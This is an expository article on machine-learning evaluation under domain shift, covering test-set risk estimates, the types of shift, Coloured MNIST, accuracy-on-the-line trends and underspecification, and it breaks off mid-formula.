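# Designing test distributions that account for domain shift

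## What a test set measures and how domains shift

A supervised machine-learning model learns from labelled examples, such as chest X-rays with diagnoses or product reviews with star ratings. To find out how well the model will handle new cases, its developers usually set aside a random part of the data before training, called the test set, and later count the model's mistakes on it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" on which the field depends. It works when the new cases resemble the old ones, but they often come from a hospital with different scanners, a later year, or a country whose users write differently. Domain shift is such a difference between the training data and the data a model meets later, and it can make a model much less accurate on the new data while its original test score stays high. According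 to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance. Designing a test distribution for domain shift means choosing or constructing test data that represent the places, periods and populations in which people will use the model.

### Risk and its estimate

Let X be an input, Y its correct label, and P the distribution of the pairs (X, Y), meaning the probabilities with which they turn up. A loss function puts a number on each mistake; the simplest gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model f on P is its expected loss:

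R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(X), Y)]

With the 0/1 loss, risk is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. Risk is also called "generalisation error", and it is defined only for a specified distribution P.

Nobody knows P in full, so testers estimate R_P(f) by the average loss on n test pairs. Because each pair comes from P, this average has expectation R_P(f). If the pairs are also independent, its variance is Var(loss)/n, which shrinks as n grows. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, say this estimate requires a model that is independent of the test data, test pairs drawn independently from one distribution, and a large enough number of pairs.

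An observed accuracy a on n test items has standard error √(a(1 − a)/n), and its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side (Miller, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024). A model with 85% accuracy therefore has an interval from 84.3% to 85.7% on 10,000 test images, and from 81.5% to 88.5% on 400. The interval relies on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. On a 20-question test, the approximation produced some intervals that extended outside the range from 0 to 100% and others of zero width. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation. In the form used in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), the true error exceeds the held-out error by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, that margin is 1.4 points, about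 twice the normal one, and it holds for any model and any P.

Two common mistakes make these intervals unreliable. The first is treating related items as independent. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test in which many questions share a passage, Miller found that the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points when the calculation accounted for this grouping. The same problem arises in a medical test set with ten scans per patient. The second mistake is reusing the test set to select models. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that if developers keep choosing whichever model has the smallest test error, that error will understate the true one. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), the gap is on the order of √(log(k)/n) for k models fixed in advance and n test examples, and as much as √(k/n) when earlier test results guide the choice of later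 models. For 100 models and 10,000 examples, leaving constants aside, these are about 2 points and 10 points.

Where the conditions do hold, the guarantee is strong because it assumes nothing about how the model works. Nickel (2024) stresses this in *No Free Delivery Service*, and adds that we infer a model's error from a test set rather than measure it. The inference holds only for the distribution the sample came from. Nickel's main example is a film recommender, where users mostly rate films the system has already shown them, but the designers want to know each user's taste across all films. Nickel proves that no estimator, including reweighted and causal ones, can give a valid estimate for most of the system from such data without strong assumptions about the world.

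A held-out sample from a distribution P supports claims about how a model f will perform on future data from P. The model's risk on another distribution Q, R_Q(f), is a separate quantity. Collecting ten times as many test examples from P will narrow the confidence interval around R_P(f) but leave R_Q(f) as uncertain as before.

### Domains

A domain is a source or setting of data with its own distribution. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, treat as domains 323 wildlife cameras in one dataset, five hospitals in another, and 2,586 authors of product reviews in a third. They write P_d for the distribution of domain d and describe both the training and the test distribution as mixtures:

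P_train = Σ q_d^train P_d and P_test = Σ q_d^test P_d

The weight q_d is the share of the data that comes from domain d. Domain shift is then a change in these weights between training and testing. Sometimes the test domains have zero weight in training, as when a hospital buys a model trained on other hospitals' data. In other cases, every test domain occurs in training and only the proportions differ.

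Because risk is an average, a model's risk on a mixture of domains is the weighted average of its risks on each domain, and a single score can hide large differences between them. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a model that classifies land use from satellite images reached 55.3% accuracy in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa. The model would score 53% on a test set with nine American images for every African one, and 35% if the proportions were reversed.

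A random split weights the test data the same way as the training data. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, accept it as a reasonable test of in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution. To test out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on data from any other distribution, the tester must decide how to divide the data and what shift the division should represent. Shuffling can destroy the information needed for this decision. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The original images came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would look alike. As a result, the shuffled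 version can't be used to measure how well a model performs on a new group of writers.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution factorises in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(X)P(Y|X) = P(Y)P(X|Y), and the standard types of shift differ in which factor moves.

Under **covariate shift**, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. Brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for any given picture does not. Changes in P(X) are easy to find. *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* compared three intensive-care datasets in pairs and found highly statistically significant differences in 18 to 29 of 48 clinical measurements per pair. Such a test does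 not show whether the differences hurt a model's performance.

Under **label shift**, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays the same. During a flu outbreak, more people have flu but its symptoms don't change, as *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) observes. Suppose 60% of people with flu have a cough, as do 10% of people without it. The probability that someone with a cough has flu is then about 6% when 1% of the population has flu, and 40% when 10% does. A model that learned the 6% figure will badly underestimate flu during the outbreak. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms.

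Under **concept shift**, P(Y|X) changes, so the same input should now get a different label. *Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening, diagnosis, precise treatment* gives the example of a radiologist who might have labelled certain patchy patterns on chest X-rays as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 afterwards.

Usage varies. Some authors reserve "concept shift" for cases in which P(X) stays fixed, and others apply it to any change in P(Y|X), which is the sense used from here on. The types then overlap, since the flu outbreak changes P(Y|X) as well. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, avoid the overlap by counting only two parts. With T marking whether an example belongs to the training data or to the later data, and I standing for mutual information, they write

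I(X,Y; T) = I(X; T) + I(Y; T | X)

so that total shift equals covariate shift plus concept shift. They then prove that the sum of a model's training error and its later error, each measured as a divergence between true and predicted label probabilities, cannot fall below a multiple of the concept term. Where concept shift exists, a model that fits the training distribution perfectly must make errors afterwards, however much training data it had.

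Pure cases are rare in practice, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that covariate shift alone or label shift alone is too narrow an assumption for common tasks. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* expects all three shifts when a model moves from a Boston general hospital to a specialist heart centre: patients would have higher baseline values of a cardiac blood marker, the rate of deterioration would differ, and staff might intervene earlier, so the same readings would less often precede a crisis. Sometimes only the record-keeping changes. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) trained yearly models of in-hospital death on records from 2008 to 2019 and tested each model on every year. The data fell into two clusters, before and after the hospital replaced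 one international system of diagnosis codes (about 13,000 codes) with its successor (about 68,000). The change coincided with worse predictions, even though the researchers had first mapped both systems onto common chapters.

The usual definition of concept shift does not apply to inputs that never occur in training. If no training image is as dark as the night images, for example, the training distribution has no P(Y|X) for the night images to compare with the new one. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) extends the definition to such inputs by pairing each new input with training inputs and comparing the labels across pairs. It chooses the pairs by optimal transport, which matches two distributions so that the total distance between paired inputs is as small as possible. This requires a sensible measure of distance between inputs.

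### Stable and unstable features

Shift rarely affects everything in the input equally. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on photographs in which most cows are on green pasture and most camels are in desert. It learns to tell the animals apart by the landscape and then fails on cows at the beach, although the animal's outline would have worked in both settings.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) defines a feature as stable if the distribution of the label given that feature is the same in every domain, and unstable if it depends on the domain. Stability is therefore relative to a list of domains. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) describes such lists (sites, experimental regimes, time periods) as fixed by the design of the study, so a feature that is stable across four hospitals may be unstable once a fifth is added. A stable feature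 is not necessarily useful, since a feature unrelated to the label is stable as long as the label frequencies do not change. A feature can also be unstable even if the label causes it at the same rate in every domain. In the flu example, flu causes coughing as often as before, but the chance of flu given a cough rises with the outbreak, so the cough is unstable.

### A digit's shape and its colour

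Arjovsky and colleagues built a small artificial case, Coloured MNIST, in which every quantity is known. The task is to sort handwritten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. They swapped the label on a random quarter of the images, so the digit's shape is a stable feature that matches the label 75% of the time in every domain. They then coloured each digit red or green. Colour is an unstable feature, matching the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in another of equal size, and 10% in the new domain.

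A shape-only rule scores 75% everywhere. A colour-only rule scores (90% + 80%)/2 = 85% in distribution and 10% in the new domain.

A model that sees both might be expected to combine them and do better than either. Given the label, shape and colour err independently, so the shares multiply:

| Colour agrees with label | Shape agrees with label | Share of training distribution | Share of new domain |
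|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| yes | no | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| no | yes | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| no | no | 3.75% | 22.5% |

When the two cues point to the same class, the best guess is that class. When they conflict, colour is right in 21.25% of all training cases and shape in 11.25%, so the best guess is the class colour points to, which is correct in 65% of conflicts. The most accurate in-distribution predictor therefore matches the colour rule on every image. Its accuracy is 63.75% + 21.25% = 85% in distribution and falls to 10% in the new domain.

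Real networks come close to this. With ordinary training, which minimises average loss on the pooled training data, Arjovsky and colleagues obtained 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the new one. The 87.4% exceeds the theoretical 85%, presumably because the network had memorised some of the swapped labels. The same training on greyscale images gave 73.5% in the training domains and 73.0% in the new one.

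The shape rule is not the best possible predictor in the new domain either. Anyone who knew that the colours had reversed could predict the opposite of the colour and score 90%. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* studies when a model can exploit such unstable features without labels from the new domain. A reversed colour correlation can arise from either concept shift or covariate shift. In Coloured MNIST, the most likely label for a red 7 changes between domains, which is concept shift. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) constructs a variant with the same rates of agreement between colour and label (90%, 80% and 10%), but shape fully determines the label, and the colour association comes from selecting which images enter each domain. P(Y|X) therefore stays the same, and the shift is purely covariate.

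In many real datasets, models with higher ID accuracy also have higher OOD accuracy. Here, the colour rule leads by ten points ID but trails by 65 points OOD. A random held-out set of 10,000 training-domain images would have given a correct estimate of the colour rule's ID accuracy, 85% give or take 0.7 points. Scoring the two training domains separately would still have ranked colour first in each, at 90% and 80% against 75%. The only sign of trouble would have been the ten-point difference in colour's accuracy between the two domains.

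## When in-distribution accuracy predicts accuracy under shift

In Coloured MNIST, the colour rule lost 75 points of accuracy in the new domain and the shape rule lost none. Learning theory has a classical bound on such losses. For a model f, a training distribution D and a new distribution D′,

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where d is a distance between the two distributions. The simplest choice for d is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one event. The bound then follows at once. "The model answers correctly" is itself an event, so its probability cannot change by more than the largest change there is.

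In Coloured MNIST the distance is 0.75, because the event "colour matches label" falls from 85% to 10%. The colour rule's accuracy falls by exactly that much, 75 points. The shape rule has an ID accuracy of 75%, so the bound permits any accuracy from 0 to 100% in the new domain. A distance of 0.02 would have limited the change in each rule's accuracy to two points, but realistic shifts are rarely so small. If two hospitals' scanners leave visibly different marks on every image, the distance is 1 and the bound permits any change in accuracy, even when the diagnosis is equally easy in both places. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) calls the bound over-pessimistic because it lets a model's errors fall on any set of examples, while real models can err only in certain patterns.

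Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, add that nobody can estimate total variation accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. They replace it with a distance that depends on H, the set of models under consideration. Leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound is

error_D′(f) ≤ error_D(f) + ½d_HΔH + λ

The middle term is the largest change between the two domains in the disagreement rate of any two models in H, and testers can estimate it from unlabelled data. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old-domain and new-domain error for any single model in H. Suppose H contains all the rules that use only a digit's shape and colour. The shape rule and the colour rule disagree on 32.5% of training images and 70% of new ones, so the middle term is 37.5 points. The shape rule has the lowest combined error, 25% in each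 domain, so λ is 50 points. The bound on the colour rule's error in the new domain is therefore 15 + 37.5 + 50 = 102.5%, which rules nothing out because error can't exceed 100%.

### Rebuilding two well-known test sets

Much more regular behaviour appeared in an experiment that tested whether image classifiers' scores reflected familiarity with particular test images. Researchers had tuned classifiers against the same public test sets for years. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. Accuracy fell by 4 to 10 points for a broad range of models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they tested more models and extended the work to ImageNet, a much larger benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

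The researchers repeated the original collection procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10.1, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the original, matched the mix of search keywords within each class, and had two of their own team do the labelling that students had done originally. For ImageNet-V2, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk viewed grids of 48 candidates and selected those showing the target class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. The researchers then sampled ten images per class so that the selection frequencies matched those of the original test images.

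Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where sampling error was only about one point. The order of the models hardly changed. The top ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third, while AlexNet, an early deep network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed 64th. Straight lines fitted the results well:

CIFAR-10: acc_new = 1.69 × acc_orig − 72.7%
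ImageNet: acc_new = 1.11 × acc_orig − 20.2%

Both slopes exceed 1, so later models gained more on the new images than on the old ones. They should have gained less if developers had mostly been learning the quirks of the old test images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that reuse of the test set was an unlikely cause of the drop.

The size of the drop depended on small choices in collecting the images. When the researchers instead took the ten photographs per class with the highest selection frequency from the same pool, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set, not 12 points lower. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) then showed that the matching was flawed because selection frequency is a noisy measurement with only about ten workers per image. The makers of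 ImageNet had already filtered out unclear photographs, but the new Flickr pool still contained many, so a new photograph with a high score was more likely to be a mediocre one that had scored well by chance. With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. So a rebuilt test set can rank models fairly reliably and still give a misleading estimate of how much accuracy they lose.

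### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined whether the pattern holds for larger shifts and other kinds of model. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests to large neural networks, and ran 100,000 test-set evaluations. For each pair of distributions, they plotted every model as a point, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other.

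They rescaled both axes with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which converts a probability into the corresponding position on a standard normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The reason for rescaling is that accuracy cannot leave the range from 0 to 100%, whereas a straight line eventually does. The CIFAR-10 line above, for example, gives negative accuracy to any model that scored below 43% on the original test. Probits have no such limits. For 66 ImageNet models, rescaling cut the largest miss from 4.4 points to 1.0, according to Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*

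R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy, here in probits, that the fitted line accounts for:

| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, images from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
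| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite and wildlife rows matter most for a tester because those shifts come from applications rather than from an attempt to copy a benchmark. The line can also fit loosely, leaving almost half the variation unexplained among the wildlife models trained from scratch.

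A high R² could mean only that the models resembled one another. To test this, Miller and colleagues varied one thing at a time on the shift from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, another reproduction. They changed model size, regularisation and optimiser settings, tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the training images. Each change moved models along the existing line, with R² at 0.99 throughout. More data of the same kind improved OOD accuracy by as much as the line predicted from the gain in ID accuracy.

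The distance bound cannot capture this regularity because it makes OOD accuracy predictable only by forcing it close to ID accuracy. In these experiments, ID accuracy predicted OOD accuracy even though the two were far apart. Some shifts, such as tissue slides from a new hospital, showed no clear linear relationship, and *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced a negative correlation by combining noisy labels with irrelevant features.

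### Predicting a new model's accuracy

To use the trend, an evaluator needs its slope and intercept. Suppose the evaluator has tested two ImageNet models on labelled ImageNet-V2 images. AlexNet went from 56.5% to 44.0%, and ResNet-152, a deeper network, from 78.3% to 67.0%. In probits these are the points (0.164, −0.151) and (0.782, 0.440), and the line through them has slope 0.955 and intercept −0.307. A third network, PNASNet, scores 82.9% on ImageNet, which is 0.950 in probits. Its predicted result is

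Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = 0.955 × 0.950 − 0.307 = 0.600, so acc_OOD = Φ(0.600) = 72.6%

Recht and colleagues measured 72.2%.

Nothing in the original ImageNet data could have supplied the numbers 0.955 and −0.307. The version of the new test set with the highest selection frequencies came from the same pool of photographs, and a line fitted to it would have predicted a rise for the average model instead of a drop. The evaluator therefore has to label some data from the new domain and run several models on it. With those labels in hand, testing PNASNet directly would be just as easy. The line becomes useful afterwards, when developers produce further models and the evaluator can forecast their OOD accuracy from an ordinary held-out test. Miller and colleagues conjecture that for several of their shifts such forecasts are accurate to within one point, provided the model comes from ordinary training on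 the ID data. (*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) estimates the slope and intercept without labels, from how often models agree with each other.)

The quality of the forecast depends on the data used to fit the line. A line fitted to results on a few hundred labelled images is uncertain because those results have wide confidence intervals. The models must also differ enough in accuracy. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) fitted a line to 24 image models with ID accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%, but considered this range too narrow to determine the line properly.

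Choosing between models requires less information than forecasting their accuracy. If the line slopes upwards, the model with the highest ID accuracy is also the best choice for the new domain, regardless of the exact slope and intercept. This is less reliable when models are nearly tied, as the changes in order at the top of the ImageNet ranking show.

### Why the points fall on a line

Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how a line could arise, with the warning that it should not be taken as the true explanation. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty). If difficulty in a test set follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, then

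Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = (s − m)/√(v + 1)

Results on both test sets are straight-line functions of the same skill s, so plotting one against the other also gives a straight line. A negative intercept means that the new images are harder on average, and a slope below 1 means that their difficulty varies more. The ranking of the models stays the same because skill is a single number that the shift does not change. This assumption is also the weak point of this account, since the colour rule and the shape rule clearly differ in more than their level of one skill.

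Miller and colleagues derive a line from the data instead. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 and the input is a point in d dimensions, scattered around μy with standard deviation σ in every direction. The shift changes the mean to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation to γσ. A linear classifier with weight vector θ of length 1 has probit accuracy θ·μ/σ before the shift. Afterwards it has

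(α/γ) × (θ·μ/σ) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ)

The first part is a line with slope α/γ. The second depends on how closely θ aligns with Δ, and in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. If β = γσ, then with 95% probability their theorem limits the deviation from the line to 0.27 probits in 100 dimensions and 0.009 probits in 100,000.

The derivation assumes that Δ is independent of the classifier, so an adversary who chose the shift after seeing the classifiers could make the linear relationship fail. It also requires the data's covariance to keep its shape. The researchers tested this requirement by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 test images. As the theory predicts, the linear fit was better when the noise had the same covariance as the images (R² = 0.93) than when it had equal strength in all directions (R² = 0.44). However, the theoretical line passes through the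 origin, while the ImageNet-V2 line has an intercept of −0.307, which the theory does not explain.

Mania and Sra make no assumption about the shape of the data and look at which examples each model gets right. Suppose that each of three models gets right every example that a weaker one does. The accuracy gap between the weakest and middle models is then the share of examples that only the two better models get right, and the gap between the middle and best models is the share that only the best gets right. A shift can change both shares. If they grow or shrink by about the same factor, the three models stay close to one line when accuracy on the new data is plotted against accuracy on the original data. If each model still gets right everything that a weaker one does on the new data, the ranking cannot reverse, because neither share can be negative.

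When 66 ImageNet models were compared in pairs, only the weaker model was right on fewer than 9% of images, and on fewer than 5% in about three quarters of pairs. If errors were independent, the figure would be 18% for models with 60% and 70% accuracy. The shift from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 was also mild. It changed the size of slices by factors between 0.69 and 1.38, apart from small additive allowances.

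Neither ordered models nor a mild shift is enough alone to guarantee a linear trend. In one of Mania and Sra's examples, perfectly ordered models with accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% score 50%, 90% and 90% after a large shift. In another, the shift is as mild as the one between the two ImageNet sets, but the models err independently, and the middle model lands 16.3 points off the line through the other two. If the models had been perfectly ordered, it could have been at most 5.5 points off.

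Coloured MNIST violates both conditions. The shape rule is less accurate than the colour rule in distribution, but on 11.25% of training images it is right and the colour rule is wrong. In the new domain, this share grows sixfold, to 67.5%. A tester can use in-distribution data alone to measure how often a weaker model is right where a stronger one is wrong, which gives some warning, but measuring how that share changes requires labels from the new domain. Mania and Sra leave open why image models are so similar, including whether the training data or the type of model is responsible.

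### Pretraining and larger models

Many developers now start from a model trained on another, larger dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own task. Such a model has seen data from outside the ID distribution, so there is less reason to expect it to fall on the same line as models trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues found that whether it does depends on the task. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, fine-tuned ImageNet models had higher accuracy on both tests but stayed on the line of the models trained from scratch. On the wildlife cameras, they followed a different line. One conjecture is that training on ImageNet's photographs helps a model handle unfamiliar camera angles. This would help with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above.

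ImageNet models that had never trained on CIFAR-10 also deviated from the linear trend. Their accuracy was still lower on the reproduced test set than on the original, but the drop was smaller than usual. Part of the usual drop therefore comes from fitting the original training data, and part from harder images in the reproduced set.

A model's height above the line is its "effective robustness", the OOD accuracy beyond what its ID accuracy predicts. In the comparison that Mania and Sra cite, only CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, had improved robustness on ImageNet-V2. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), vision-language models like CLIP took 14 of the top 15 places for OOD accuracy. The best reached 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best self-supervised model trained on a large dataset. These are raw accuracies, so higher ID accuracy may explain some of the lead.

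The training recipe may also matter. *Perception Encoder* (2025) kept the dataset fixed and changed the pretraining procedure step by step. One change added 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.4 on an average of robustness tests, and another added 0.3 and 0.9. The gains under shift were about three times the ImageNet gains, well above the slope of 1.11 for ImageNet-V2. This does not prove that the model is off the line, because any line with a slope above 1 produces larger gains under shift, and the harder tests in the average may have steeper lines than ImageNet-V2.

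Model size, by contrast, seems to help mainly by raising ID accuracy. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested image classifiers under gradually increasing disturbances and found that larger models lost less accuracy. After controlling for ID accuracy, it found a correlation of −0.36 between size and OOD accuracy in one family of models, so the extra parameters brought no further benefit in that family.

The largest recent study of this kind concerns language models. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are saved states of models during training. They plotted the loss on one dataset against the loss on another and found smooth curves of the form

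L_y ≈ K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

where E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from one corpus moved it slightly. Replacing the Llama architecture with Mamba, which works on quite different principles, barely moved it, and neither did changes to model size, context length or optimiser. For an evaluator, this suggests fitting a separate curve for each pretraining dataset and sharing it across architectures. A forecast of loss is not yet a forecast of accuracy, though. On one set of science questions, Mamba's loss followed the curve while its accuracy never rose above chance.

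Some studies also control for this trend. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tests whether language models that do well on one OOD dataset do well on another. It first subtracts the performance predicted from in-domain results, because otherwise the models' general quality would produce most of the correlation. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* mainly reports OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, but it also checks this ratio against a probit line. Later checkpoints gained OOD accuracy, but less than the line predicted from their ID gains.

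## When in-distribution accuracy misleads

The linear trends that Miller and colleagues found cover models whose ID accuracies differ by tens of points, but developers usually choose among good models with nearly equal scores. Within that narrow range, ID accuracy may not predict accuracy in a new domain, and on some datasets the models with higher ID accuracy do worse in the new domain.

### Equal test scores, different models

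*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) illustrates one cause with a standard epidemic model. Infected people pass on the disease at rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate β − 1/D but not β or D separately. Suppose one fit gives β = 0.2 and D = 10, and another gives β = 1.1 and D = 1. In both, infections grow at a rate of 0.1 per day, doubling about every week, so both match the early data. But the first predicts that 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 0.4%.

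ID accuracy can also mislead when a training procedure is underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues write F* for the set of models whose risk on the training distribution is close to the lowest achievable, and a procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of F*. These models score about the same on a held-out test from the training distribution, so which one the developer gets depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set a network's initial weights. F* may include a model that works well in the new domain, but ID accuracy gives no reason to prefer it. Coloured MNIST is different because every well-trained model there follows colour and fails in the same way.

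To see how much this matters in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times on the same data, changing only the random seed. After confirming that the copies had nearly equal ID accuracy, they tested them on shifted data. They measured how much the copies' results differed, whether ID accuracy predicted the differences, and whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. Changing the seed explores only a small part of F*, so the spread across all of F* is probably larger than the one they found.

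Their image experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger one pretrained on 300 million images. For BiT they varied only the fine-tuning, including the way of drawing the initial weights. The shifted tests were ImageNet photographs with strong artificial distortions, and ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets:

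| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much as on ordinary ones. None of the correlations between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on distorted images was distinguishable from zero. On ObjectNet, the spread was half a point or less, compared with a 26-point gap between the two kinds of network. A tight linear trend across many kinds of model can therefore coexist with an in-distribution score that is uninformative among copies of one model.

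The medical results are more mixed. Ten copies of a model for detecting diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set (p = 0.007, allowing for the smaller number of new images). Two of these copies gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar camera types but not on the new one. D'Amour and colleagues also tested ten copies of a skin-condition classifier on four skin types, and accuracy varied more than expected by chance on only one of them (p = 0.03). With four comparisons, at least one p-value that low would occur by chance about one time in nine.

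Pretraining BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuning each version 20 times produced 100 models that all scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. They differed much more in their reliance on gender stereotypes. The correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on the ordinary test had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with accuracy on HANS, a test on which the shortcut of counting shared words fails.

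Linear models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 of them to predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of a cluster, and each of the 1,000 models used a different selection. Their errors were almost the same for British people, who supplied the training data, but varied widely for people of other backgrounds. The rank correlation between a model's errors on the two groups was 0.135. A standard rule for choosing variants did no better than random choice on the second group.

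D'Amour and colleagues also analysed an adversarial shift, the case Miller and colleagues' derivation leaves out. They took copies of a simple network that had different random weights but equal in-distribution error, then chose a small shift to harm one of them. That copy's error roughly tripled, while the error of an independent copy barely changed.

The result of a shifted test therefore applies only to the trained copy tested. If developers retrain the model with the same recipe, they need to repeat the test. To compare two training methods, they need to test models trained from several seeds with each method.

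### When higher accuracy in one domain costs accuracy in another

Camelyon17 is a collection of lymph-node tissue images from five hospitals, and the task is to detect tumours. Networks that differ only in their pretraining seed reach similar ID accuracy on it but very different accuracy in a new hospital, which is the pattern underspecification would produce. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found that even within a single network, higher ID accuracy could go with lower OOD accuracy.

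Teney and colleagues started from ten such networks. Each one turns an image into a list of features, and a final linear layer turns the features into a diagnosis. They kept the features fixed and retrained only the final layer, using ten seeds and stopping after one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every network, the classifiers with higher ID accuracy had lower accuracy in the new hospital. But the differences in ID accuracy were so small that some of the patterns were visible only in enlarged plots.

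To cover a wider range, they trained 24 final layers at a time and added a penalty for similarity between them:

loss = classification loss + 10 × Σ_x Σ_{i<j} ∇g_i(h) · ∇g_j(h)

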